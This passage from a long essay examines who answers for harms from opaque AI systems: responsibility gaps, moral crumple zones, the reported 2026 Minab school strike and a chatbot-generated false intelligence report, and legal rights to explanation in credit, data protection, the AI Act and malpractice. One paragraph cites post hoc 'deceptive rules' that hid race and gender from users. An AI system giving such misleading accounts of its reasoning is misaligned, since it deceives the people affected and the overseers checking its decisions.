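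### The argument that nobody is responsible

In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap". Applied to the Saturday death, his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person is responsible for a harm only if they had enough control over its cause and could have foreseen it.
2. The doctor could not foresee the error, because the screen did not show that the score depended on the specialist team.
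3. The engineers could not foresee it either, because they never wrote a rule about specialist teams. The fitting produced one from old records.
4. The network cannot be responsible, since it cannot understand a reproach or owe anyone an explanation.
5. Nobody else had more control or knowledge than the doctor and the engineers.
6. Therefore nobody is fully responsible for the death.

Matthias thought society would have to either stop using such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or live with the responsibility gap. His argument is most plausible for machines that keep learning in use and act without waiting for approval. The hospital's network does neither. Its parameters are fixed, so the engineers could test the exact function they were selling, and a doctor can refuse any option it produces.

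Whether premise 3 is true also depends on what "foresee" means. A motorist with worn tyres can predict that the car may skid, though not where, and most people would hold the motorist responsible for the crash. Similarly, the engineers could not have predicted this patient's death, but they could have known that hospital records go out of date and that past treatment distorts predictions. The researchers working on pneumonia in the 1990s did not use their neural networks on patients because they expected errors that they could not yet identify. If foreseeing the kind of error is enough for responsibility, premise 3 is false.

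Premise 5 is also doubtful. Whoever drew up the rota knew that the specialists were absent on Saturdays, and someone at the supplier could have discovered that their presence lowered some scores. Either fact alone was harmless, and nobody knew both. The hospital's managers could have fixed this failure to pass on information without understanding the network.

### Replies to the argument

Managers who buy a system without knowing what drives its advice can answer for the decision to buy it, even if they could not predict any particular error. They could have asked for a list of inputs, compared weekday with weekend results, or delayed the purchase. People reason the same way about drunk drivers, who may have no control over the car at the moment of the crash but did control whether they drank. This reasoning applies less well to the night doctor, who did not choose the system and has to write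 a justification whenever they refuse its advice.

It also leaves some cases unexplained. Suppose the managers made all these checks and found the system better than any alternative, but a patient then died because of a fault that no reasonable test would have found. The managers took a justified risk and nobody acted wrongly. Similarly, a patient with an unknown allergy can die from a well-tested drug, and most people would call that bad luck. The managers would still owe the family an explanation of which tests they ran and why they thought those tests were enough.

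Some duties come with a position, regardless of what the person holding it knew. A ship's captain has to answer for a grounding that happened while they were asleep, and a hospital director has to answer for a ward they have never visited. The director may have to explain why they did not know what was happening there. This seems the most useful approach to black boxes, because somebody has to answer even if no one ever understood the model. But it does not establish who deserves blame. An organisation could also abuse it by naming a junior employee as the system's "responsible owner" without giving them the power to switch the system off.

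The philosopher Daniel Tigard argued in 2021 that technology creates no responsibility gap, because responsibility is a flexible set of practices that can adapt to new technologies. He is right that a family can still demand explanations, criticise and seek changes when no single person meets every condition in premise 1. His suggestion that these practices can extend to the machines themselves is harder to accept, because the family can't question the network about the death, even though engineers can correct it by retraining it.

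Peter Königs, another philosopher, challenged defenders of the gap in 2022 to explain more exactly when it arises and why it would be bad. He does not think that gaps would have the harmful consequences people fear, or that they would conflict with the rules for conduct in war. On the ward, a compensation fund could pay the family, and a regulator could withdraw the system, without anyone finding a culprit. But if managers could escape blame by buying systems that nobody understands, they would have a motive to buy them and to avoid learning about the systems' faults. Making managers answer for the purchase would weaken that motive.

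### When blame falls on the nearest person

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worries instead that people will find someone to blame too easily. In 2019 she described a "moral crumple zone", named after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. She argues that the nearest human in an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

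One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open and was letting cooling water escape. A light on the control panel went out when the system sent the valve a signal to close, whether or not the valve had closed. The operators misunderstood the situation and reduced the emergency cooling, and early accounts focused on their mistakes. They did make mistakes, but the panel's designers had given them no direct indication of whether the valve was open.

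The night doctor is in a similar position. The hospital's log has the doctor's name beside the decision, while the choice of cut-off is recorded in the minutes of an old meeting. The supplier's manual may also state that clinicians remain responsible for every decision. Yet even very experienced radiologists lost almost half their accuracy when a supposed AI product gave wrong suggestions, so a hospital that relies on doctors to catch errors should expect them to miss many, and disciplining one doctor would do little to change this.

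Matthias wrote about who deserves blame, while Elish describes who receives it, so both can be right about the same death. To judge whether blaming the doctor is fair, reviewers could ask whether the doctor had time to check the option, access to the facts that would have exposed the error, and the authority to refuse. On Saturday the doctor could have ordered a transfer, but did not know that the absent team mattered to the score and, with 20 options to check that night, may not have had time to find out. But if the patient was visibly struggling to breathe and the doctor never went to look, blame would be fair whatever the screen displayed.

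### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war that the United States and Israel launched against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles struck an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, which carries Bloomberg's account of the Pentagon's internal inquiry. ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026) lists the dead as 120 pupils, 26 staff, nine parents and a worker from a nearby clinic. The Pentagon has not published the inquiry's report, so its findings are known mainly from anonymous officials who spoke to Bloomberg.

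These officials described a series of smaller failures rather than one catastrophic decision. The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound, and the site was still classified as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Commercial satellite images showed walls and separate entrances by 2017, and a soccer pitch and play markings in 2018. An American analyst noticed changes as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database.

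The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, citing an earlier New York Times report, adds that targeting officials used images about seven years old that did not show the school. Such images would date from around 2019, when the walls were already standing, so either the age is approximate or the people who looked at them did not recognise a school.

Time was short, and the Trump administration wanted an overwhelming first assault. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours. US Central Command (Centcom), which carried out the strike, used Palantir's Maven Smart System, software that combines more than 150 data inputs and helps staff coordinate operations. Maven cut work on target lists from hours to several minutes. The Defense Department had presented such speed as a success. In testimony to the House Armed Services Committee in May, Stanley (2026) credited the growing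 use of Maven with cutting the time needed to synchronise targeting in Centcom's region from weeks to hours.

The Pentagon had also dismantled most of the units that work to prevent civilian harm. Centcom's team had shrunk from ten people to one, and no one from any such unit reviewed the Minab site. The officials attributed this partly to the cuts and partly to a decision not to involve the specialists in planning. The review had become routine but was not mandatory.

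Reviewing 1,000 targets for ten minutes each would take one specialist about 167 hours, or ten specialists about 17 hours each. Even so, it is unclear whether a review would have raised doubts about the school.

The officials said that some Centcom staff relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. The Los Angeles Times account does not establish why they expected this. Palantir said it was not responsible for the data or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and its spokesperson said there was no evidence that its software was at fault. Two people familiar with the contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for data quality. They added that users of such tools often expect something different from what the contract specifies.

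None of this shows that a model's opacity caused the strike. The known error was a wrong classification in the intelligence, and a formula as readable as the hospital's would also have recommended the site if someone had entered it as a Revolutionary Guard facility. The staff reportedly misunderstood whether the system checked its data at all, which they could have learned from a sentence in a manual. The unpublished report may still show that the model played a larger part.

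Matthias's argument therefore fits this case badly. An analyst had noticed the changes years earlier, so it is hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen the error. Whoever compressed the schedule and reduced the checks could also have foreseen that mistakes would increase, even without knowing anything about Minab. The problem of many hands fits better, because a target passes through analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers, commanders and launch crews, and each may assume that somebody else has checked the basic facts.

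Having many stages of review can give false comfort. If five reviewers each had an even chance of noticing an error, independently of one another, all five would miss it only about 3 per cent of the time (0.5^5). But if all five rely on the same outdated entry, their failures are no longer independent, and in the extreme case where they all notice the error or all miss it, they miss it half the time. A launch crew at the end of such a chain would be in Elish's crumple zone, since it fires the missile and probably knows least about how the target was classified.

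Palantir's denial doesn't settle whether it is accountable. According to the same account, the company employs former senior military officials, including some at Centcom's headquarters, to keep the software working. If these employees knew what users expected of Maven, the company could have corrected those expectations, but no one has reported that they knew. After the strike, Palantir added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with the work said these functions had already caught some anomalies. This suggests that such a check was technically feasible, but it doesn't prove that the company had a duty to provide it earlier.

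Several forums have tried to obtain an explanation. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that Centcom had appointed a general from outside the command to investigate the strike on an Iranian school (Fox News, *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*, 2026). An outside general is more independent than a member of Centcom's staff, but the command under investigation still commissioned the inquiry. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cites CNN's report that the military delayed a related intelligence review.

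A United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime, and said that the failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". The mission's findings are not binding, as Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes, although they could serve as evidence in later proceedings. A court in Tehran held its first hearing on the families' compensation claims in late November, but it has no obvious means of making the United States pay.

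Congress has more power over the Pentagon, but has not yet obtained the report. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* describes a clause in the House defence bill that would require the Pentagon to hand over the report within 30 days of its completion. As long as the Pentagon decides when the report is complete, it can delay that deadline. Officials told Bloomberg that the inquiry had been all but complete for months, but the Pentagon maintained in October that it was still going on.

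The Senate's draft contains similar language, and negotiators were still working on the overall bill in early December, according to Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA*. ABC Color reported on 27 November that the Pentagon had still not released its conclusions. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Centcom, had linked the impact to an American attack in his May testimony, but Washington had not formally acknowledged responsibility.

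### The report about a Chinese ship

Staff in the Minab case knew that they were using Maven, but in a second case commanders may not have known that AI was involved. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, reported for CNN that an intelligence report had circulated through the American military that spring, during the war with Iran. It claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

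The military was preparing to intercept the ship, with aircraft in the air and armed personnel getting ready to board, when officials examined the report more closely. They called off the operation after finding that an analyst had used an AI chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN relied on four anonymous sources and did not specify what the ship was carrying. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

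According to Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*, the analyst had also used AI to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, the kind of document that military officials trust. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* says that the document was formatted like any other report and that commanders treated it as accurate. These accounts imply but do not directly state that the commanders did not know a chatbot had produced the finding.

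If that is right, the argument that relying on an unexplained system is itself a decision does not apply to the commanders. They decided to rely on an analyst's report, as commanders do every day, and had no reason to ask which model it came from or how often that model was wrong. The night doctor, by contrast, can at least see that 0.73 came from a computer. The analyst did choose to use the chatbot and pass on its conclusion. The commanders can still answer for how much confirmation they required before sending armed people towards a Chinese ship.

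How much the analyst should answer for depends on who selected the chatbot's material, and the retellings differ on this. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* says the analyst fed the chatbot a mixture of classified intercepts and public information. Știrile ProTV says the chatbot combined public information with intercepts held in government databases. An analyst who selected the material had read at least some of it and was well placed to notice that the conclusion did not follow. If the chatbot found the material itself, the analyst may never have seen it, and the people who connected the chatbot to those databases would share some of the accountability.

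Blaming only the analyst would let others avoid responsibility. CNN's sources said that similar errors had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community, that the military had no single set of rules for using these tools, and that pressure to produce intelligence faster made mistakes more likely. The sources are anonymous and may have reasons for criticising the policy. But if they are right, the officials who distributed chatbots without common rules could have foreseen that a false finding would eventually appear in a report.

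Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, have asked for inspectors general to have unrestricted access to both cases. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* notes that the material they released does not independently establish either failure. The senators' letter refers to an "AI-targeting platform relying on outdated geospatial data" in Minab, which presents the platform as the main actor. Pentagon officials described over-reliance on AI, which puts the fault with its users, while Palantir's statement focuses on the data. Each description suggests a different person to question, so an inquiry should establish the sequence of events before adopting any of them.

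### What an inquiry needs to reconstruct

On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the House of Representatives, held a hearing on AI in military targeting. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over targeting decisions. They also discussed the difficulty of reconstructing how a system reached a recommendation and investigators' limited ability to establish AI's role.

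An organisation can remove part of the difficulty by keeping the right records. For the Saturday death, an inquiry would need the patient's record as it stood when the system calculated the score, the version of the network, the cut-off and a screenshot. The inquiry could then change the specialist team from present to absent and run the network again, without needing to understand how it works. The score would rise from 0.27 to 0.73 and cross the cut-off, showing that the outdated entry had changed the option.

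Without the original record, the same test could mislead. Suppose an administrator corrected the list of teams on Sunday. If the inquiry ran the network on the corrected record, it would get 0.73 and conclude that the doctor had ignored a proposal to transfer the patient, when the screen had in fact displayed "stay".

The inquiry also needs other patients' results. Suppose it finds 70 patients for whom the screen displayed "Stay, 0.27", ten for each day of the week. If the real risk was 0.27 on weekdays and 0.73 at weekends, about 14 of the 50 weekday patients and 15 of the 20 weekend patients would have deteriorated. Someone looking only at the Saturday file could mistake the death for one of the 27 in 100 that the hospital should expect. Comparing weekday and weekend results would reveal the fault even if the investigators did not know about the specialist team.

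A chatbot is harder to test afterwards, because it may answer the same question differently each time and its supplier may have replaced the model. An inquiry into the ship report would need the exact prompt, the documents the chatbot used, the model version and its settings, and would have to ask the question many times. If the chatbot misidentified the cargo in all 50 attempts, a simple test could have exposed the fault beforehand, and the people who approved the tool should explain why nobody ran one. If it did so in only one, a test might well have missed the fault, and the more important question would be why nobody checked the conclusion against the ship's manifest.

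American agencies already have some duty to keep such material. FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* reports the National Archives' position that agencies should keep records of their AI use and its results when they rely on them to make decisions. For the ship report, a saved answer without the documents behind it would not show whether the chatbot had misread the evidence or invented the cargo. *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) addresses what lawmakers should ask defence officials about AI in targeting and the protection of civilians. For Minab, lawmakers could usefully ask which entries Maven displayed about the school, what dates those entries had, and who opened them.

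Even complete records of the system would not show whether it changed the human decision. In the simulation, Spanish family physicians often made the same mistakes as the assistant without seeing its suggestions. Even if seeing the suggestions caused the whole difference between the two conditions, it would account for only about 30 per cent of the matching errors among physicians who saw them (17 / 55.8).

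Investigators can tell these apart in a particular case only if they know what the person thought before seeing the option. If the Saturday doctor had written "stable, keep on ward" after examining the patient and before looking at the screen, the wrong score probably changed nothing, and reviewers should concentrate on the examination. If the doctor had written "consider intensive care" and changed their mind after seeing 0.27, the managers and the supplier would have much more to explain.

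## What reasons does the law require?

An inquiry like the one into the Saturday death reconstructs a decision after a disaster. Several areas of law also entitle people to reasons, or to a fair chance to dispute a decision, in more ordinary cases such as a refused loan. What a decision maker has to answer differs from one area to the next:

| Area of law | What the decision maker has to answer |
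|---|---|
| American credit law | Which factors were the main reasons for the refusal? |
| EU data protection law | How did the system use this person's data to reach this result? |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | What part did the system play, and what were the main elements of the decision? |
| American due process | Could the person check and dispute the evidence used against them? |
| Medical negligence | Would a competent doctor have done the same? |

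None of these quite matches the night doctor's question about what change in the facts would alter the score. EU data protection law comes closest.

### Refusing a loan in the United States

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, an American lender that refuses credit must give the applicant specific reasons, or tell them that they can ask for reasons. Regulation B, which implements the Act, does not allow the lender to answer that the applicant failed to reach the required score. The lender has to name the principal reasons, and under the official commentary these must be factors it actually considered. However, the lender does not have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so it can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying how many more years would have helped.

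These rules suit a scorecard, on which each factor earns a number of points and the lender adds them up. The commentary describes two acceptable ways to pick the principal reasons. The lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among applicants who only just passed, or with the average among all applicants. Suppose the pass mark is 80 and an applicant scores 60:

| Factor | Applicant | Average, just passed | Shortfall | Average, all applicants | Shortfall |
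|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 25 | 5 | 38 | 18 |
| Existing debt | 15 | 30 | 15 | 27 | 12 |
| Payment history | 25 | 26 | 1 | 30 | 5 |
| Total | 60 | 81 | 21 | 95 | 35 |

The main reason is debt by the first method and income by the second. Both answers are lawful, and the lender has not misreported anything. As with SHAP, the result depends on the baseline. Neither answer shows the applicant how to succeed. An applicant who cut their debt enough to gain the missing 15 points would still have only 75.

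A neural network doesn't assign points to each factor, so a lender has to estimate the principal reasons with an attribution method, despite the limits of such methods. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, concluded in its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that a lender must give specific reasons even if its credit algorithm is too complex for it to identify them. In a footnote, the CFPB noted that post hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, which may be impossible for some models. On this view, a lender should not use a model to refuse applicants if it can't identify the reasons for the refusals.

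Under a second circular, issued in 2023 and published in the Federal Register as *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2024), lenders could not simply tick the nearest reason on the checklist in the CFPB's sample forms. If an algorithm refused an applicant because of their occupation, for example, "insufficient income" would probably not be an adequate reason.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. The law firm Venable's summary, *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025), reports that they were among 67 documents withdrawn that day and that the notice described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final".

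The withdrawal did not change the Act or Regulation B, so lenders must still give specific and accurate reasons. But the CFPB no longer publicly rules out complexity as an excuse. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) explains that consumers' lawyers can still use the withdrawn documents in litigation. A judge may find the CFPB's old reasoning persuasive but does not have to follow it.

### When the score is the decision

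In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions include decisions necessary for a contract, but the person can then ask for human intervention and contest the result. Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions.

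In its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023 (case C-634/21), the Court of Justice of the European Union took a broader view than the word "solely" suggests. That word seems to exclude every decision aid, because a person makes the final choice. A German loan applicant, identified as OQ, had been unable to get a loan after SCHUFA, a credit agency, gave the lender a poor score. SCHUFA explained in general terms how it calculated scores but withheld the weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

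The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise nobody would have to explain the refusal properly, because the lender would not know how the agency had calculated the score and the agency could say that it had not refused anyone.

The Court did not define "draws strongly" as a percentage. The referring German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost every case. That is good evidence that banks draw strongly on the score, but it is not conclusive, since people can often agree with a score they have ignored. It would help to check whether a lender refused applications that had a low score but were strong in every other respect.

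The ruling concerned contracts, so it does not settle whether the supplier of a hospital system makes a decision when doctors routinely follow the system's score. The reasoning could extend to that case, since the doctor, like the bank, cannot explain how the score was produced.

### A refused telephone contract

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, the Court explained what "meaningful information" requires. A mobile operator had refused a woman, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that suggested her credit standing was very good, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal.

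In 2019, an Austrian court ordered the agency to explain itself. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the order, decided that the agency had already done enough, and CK sued again. The Vienna court appointed an expert, who thought CK should receive her own data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list scores it had calculated by the same rule over the surrounding year, so that CK could check whether the formula was genuine.

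The Court of Justice held that a person is entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because most people could not understand either. An agency must still explain itself when its calculations are complicated.

According to the judgment, the national court "could" find it sufficient, for profiling of this kind, to tell the person how far a variation in their data would have led to a different result. CK might learn, for instance, that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for two more years.

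The Court offered disclosure of sensitivity as one way to comply, not as a general duty, and left it out of the formal ruling at the end of the judgment. An agency could choose another kind of explanation, provided it was accurate and intelligible. The Court's sentence still gives agencies a practical reason to supply the information that principal reasons leave out.

The Court also limited the use of trade secrecy. An agency that considers some of the information secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep a rule that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was involved. CK may therefore never see the formula, but a judge can examine it and compare it with what the agency told CK.

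These rulings interpret the GDPR as it stands, but the Commission proposed amendments to it in November 2025. The European Parliament was still considering the amendments in mid-August 2026, according to *AI Act*, a law firm's review of the new rules (Kowalski, 2026).

### The AI Act and its new dates

The GDPR gives rights to the person whose data a system uses. The EU's AI Act also deals with what the night doctor needs, through duties on providers, who develop or sell a system, and deployers, who use one. Three articles matter most for systems that the Act classes as high-risk:

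- **Article 13** requires providers to make a system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it properly. The instructions must cover accuracy, known risks and the input data the system needs.
- **Article 14** requires a design that people can oversee effectively. They must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override an output.
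- **Article 26** requires deployers to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Where deployers control the input data, they must make sure it is relevant and sufficiently representative.

Article 13 might have helped the Saturday patient if the instructions had warned the hospital that scores depended on an up-to-date list of teams. But the article does not ban black boxes, and it requires information that helps to explain an output only "where applicable". Article 14 calls for awareness of automation bias, but awareness may not be enough, since even the physicians with AI training in the Pakistani trial did worse when the advice contained errors.

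None of the three articles applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include credit scoring, recruitment and the courts. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, including many medical devices.

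A provider that has sold at least one unit of a model before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. A company that launched a ward system in July 2028 could therefore sell it to private hospitals for years. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people affected by a decision the right to obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in it and of the decision's main elements (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). The decision does not have to be solely automated, so the right also applies when a person considered the score carefully before deciding.

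But this right applies only to the uses listed in Annex III, so a patient could not rely on it for an ordinary medical device unless the system also fell under a listed use such as emergency triage. It also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. In an opinion piece written before the Act was adopted, AlgoSoc questioned how much the article would add if the GDPR already contains a right to explanation. After SCHUFA, the article probably adds most where a lender considers a score but does not draw strongly on it.

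The wording also leaves room for an explanation with little detail. If Article 86 did cover the ward, the hospital could reply that the system had proposed "stay", and that the doctor had examined the patient and agreed. This describes the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but doesn't mention that the specialist team was absent. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. A court that accepted this reading would want to know more about why the system proposed "stay".

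It is unclear whether people can already use Article 86 to claim an explanation. The postponement covers only the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, on ai-act-law.eu, gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for everything that has no special date, so on a plain reading the right is in force. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in the postponed part, so a lender could argue that no system counts as high-risk before December 2027 and that nobody can yet claim an explanation. The plain reading seems stronger to the extent that Annex III lists the high-risk uses, but only a court can settle the point.

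The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so neither soldiers who use such systems nor the people they target benefit from any of these articles (Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the law, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

### Secret scores and public power

American courts have had to decide whether the government may use a secret score against someone. The Constitution requires "due process" before the government takes away a person's liberty or property, and due process normally includes a fair chance to dispute the evidence.

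Eric Loomis, the defendant in *State v. Loomis* (2016), pleaded guilty to fleeing a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The sentencing judge referred to his COMPAS scores, which put him at high risk of reoffending, and gave him six years in prison. Loomis argued that he could not test the accuracy of the scores because the company that made COMPAS kept its method secret.

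The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected Loomis's appeal. He could check his answers to the questionnaire and the public records behind the scores. The judge had other reasons for the sentence and had stated that it would have been the same without COMPAS. But the court barred judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. Reports that contain the scores must also carry warnings, for example that the method is secret, that the scores describe groups of offenders, and that studies have raised concerns about their treatment of minorities.

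Loomis could check the inputs for a wrong date or a conviction that was not his, but he could not learn from them which of the correct entries had made his score high, or whether the calculation contained an error. The warnings have a similar weakness, because they caution a judge without indicating whether this defendant's score is likely to be too high or too low.

A federal court in Texas was more sympathetic to teachers in Houston a year later. The school district rated teachers with a private company's software, which compared their students' test results with predicted results. The district used low ratings as grounds for dismissal, but the company kept the calculations secret, even from the district. The district had also told teachers that correcting one teacher's data would require rerunning the analysis for everyone, which might change other teachers' ratings.

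The judge found that the teachers had no meaningful way to make sure their scores were right. He let their due process claim go to trial but rejected their other constitutional claims. He reasoned that if a public body's secret algorithm is incompatible with due process, the body should stop using it for such decisions, and the company can keep its software secret. The district settled later in 2017, before trial, and agreed not to dismiss teachers on the basis of these scores while the teachers had no way to verify them. The decision does not bind other courts.

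The two cases differ partly in how much depended on the score. In Loomis's case the score was officially one consideration among several, while in Houston a teacher could be fired for a low rating. But the Wisconsin court had to take the sentencing judge's word that COMPAS had made no difference. The Houston approach depends instead on whether anyone can check the score, which an outsider can establish without guessing what anyone was thinking.

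### Doctors who follow or reject advice

A patient who sues a doctor for negligence usually has to show that the doctor's care fell below the standard of a competent colleague and that this caused the harm. The court considers whether a competent doctor would have kept the patient on the ward, given what was known at the time, and does not require the doctor to explain the model.

Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen worked out in 2019 how American law would probably treat a doctor whose patient was injured after AI advice:

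| The system recommended | The doctor | Likely result after an injury |
|---|---|---|
| Standard care | followed it | Not liable |
| Standard care | rejected it | Liable |
| Unusual care | followed it | Liable |
| Unusual care | rejected it | Not liable |

In all four rows, the result depends only on whether the patient received standard care, so the doctor's safest policy is to use the system to confirm what they would have done anyway. That would waste much of the system's value, because a good system is most useful when it identifies a patient who needs unusual care. The legal position could change if following such systems became standard care.

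In English law, a doctor is generally not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion supports what they did, but since a 1997 case that opinion must have a logical basis. A black-box classifier's good track record among similar patients might provide that basis, but its recommendation alone probably would not, particularly if nobody at the hospital had checked the record.

Juries decide many American cases, and they may not reason as Price and his co-authors describe. In 2021, Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer gave 2,000 American adults a story about a doctor who chose a drug dose after receiving AI advice and harmed the patient. Participants judged the doctor more favourably for accepting advice to give the standard dose, but rejecting advice to give an unusual dose gave the doctor no similar protection. Doctors who followed the system were therefore less exposed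 to liability than the table suggests.

An experiment published in 2025 by Michael Bernstein and colleagues suggests that disagreeing with an AI system can increase a radiologist's legal risk. Participants read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer and was sued. For the brain bleed, about 56 per cent sided with the patient when the radiologist had used no AI, and about 73 per cent did when an AI system had flagged the bleed and the radiologist had disagreed. When the AI had missed it too, about 50 per cent sided with the patient, which was not reliably lower than without AI. Telling participants how often the system raised false alarms made them more lenient towards the radiologist who had disagreed with it.

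Participants in such experiments read a short description, and do not hear expert witnesses or argue with other jurors. But doctors may expect real juries to react in the same way, and that alone could change what they do. If fear of a lawsuit raised the doctor's cost of refusing a transfer from the earlier 0.2 to 0.5, the doctor would refuse only when

2p + 0.5 < 1 − p, or p < 0.17

More patients would then move to intensive care against the doctor's judgement, and none of them would have grounds to sue over a missed deterioration.

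The rules on causation can also leave a bad decision uncompensated. With the losses used earlier, transferring 100 patients with a score of 0.73 was worthwhile if it prevented at least 14 of the 73 deteriorations. Many courts, however, award compensation only if proper care would more likely than not have prevented the harm. If transfer prevents 50 of the 73 deteriorations, or 68 per cent, the family can meet this test. If it prevents only 14, or 19 per cent, the doctor should still have transferred the patient, but the family would probably lose. Some American states soften this rule by allowing compensation for a lost chance of recovery.

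### If the reasons are approximations

Credit law and the GDPR both require true reasons. Regulation B requires a lender to disclose the factors it actually considered, and *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* requires an explanation of the principles actually applied. A post hoc explanation may not meet either standard. For example, the deceptive rules that Lakkaraju and Bastani showed to law students left out race and gender, which the model used. A lender that sent such rules to an applicant would be giving false reasons, even if the rules predicted its decisions well.

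An applicant would be unlikely to notice an incorrect explanation. CK had grounds for suspicion because the agency sent her a good score after she had been refused. If it had sent her a bad score and a plausible but incorrect explanation, she would have had no obvious reason to go back to court. Few applicants could check an explanation themselves, even with the formula, so it matters that European data protection authorities can demand access to everything they need for an investigation.

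For opaque models, the kind of explanation that the Court of Justice permitted but did not require is easier to enforce than the kind that American law requires. Under American law, a lender must give the principal reasons for its decision. Whether income was one of them depends on a baseline, and two honest lenders could disagree about it. The Court of Justice permitted explanations such as "You would have passed with an income of £45,000", which an inspector can check by changing the income and running the model again, without understanding the network.

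A true statement of this sort can still leave out a lot, because the lender chooses which changes to disclose. A model with 30 yes-or-no inputs has 30 possible single changes and 435 possible pairs. The lender could mention income and leave out that a different postcode would have had the same effect. If the inputs interact as they do in the hospital formula, the lender could also refuse an applicant who made two of these changes at once. An authority that suspected a particular driver would have to ask about it by name.

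Even incomplete reasons can help. An applicant refused because of "payment history" can look for a missed payment that belongs to somebody else, and a lender that has to defend its reasons must learn something about its own model. But a reason can accurately describe a model that is wrong. If an insurer truthfully told asthmatic applicants for health insurance that asthma had lowered their estimated risk, as it did in the pneumonia data, the explanation would meet the legal standard even though the model was wrong about the effect of asthma.

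## What can be done when the drivers stay hidden?

On the Saturday when the patient died, the doctor needed to know that the score of 0.27 depended on a specialist team that was off duty. The hospital could have supplied this fact, or reduced the danger without it, in several ways:

| Remedy | What it supplies | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| A model that people can read | The drivers of every score | Whether a driver causes the outcome |
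| What-if testing | The effect of each change someone tries | The effect of every other change |
| Abstention | A warning that the model is unsure | Cases where it is confident and wrong |
| Checks on site | Error rates for the hospital's own patients | Errors in groups nobody has counted |
| A different decision procedure | A human judgement formed without the score | What drove the score |

### Scoring systems and additive models

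The most direct remedy is to replace the black box with a model that people can read. A scoring system gives each case a few whole-number points, adds them up and converts the total into a risk. Rudin gives an example, produced by an algorithm from criminal records, that predicts whether someone will be arrested within three years of release. People aged 18 to 24 get one point, as do people with at least two prior arrests, and people aged 40 or over lose one. Two further points depend on other details of the arrest record.

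| Total points | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
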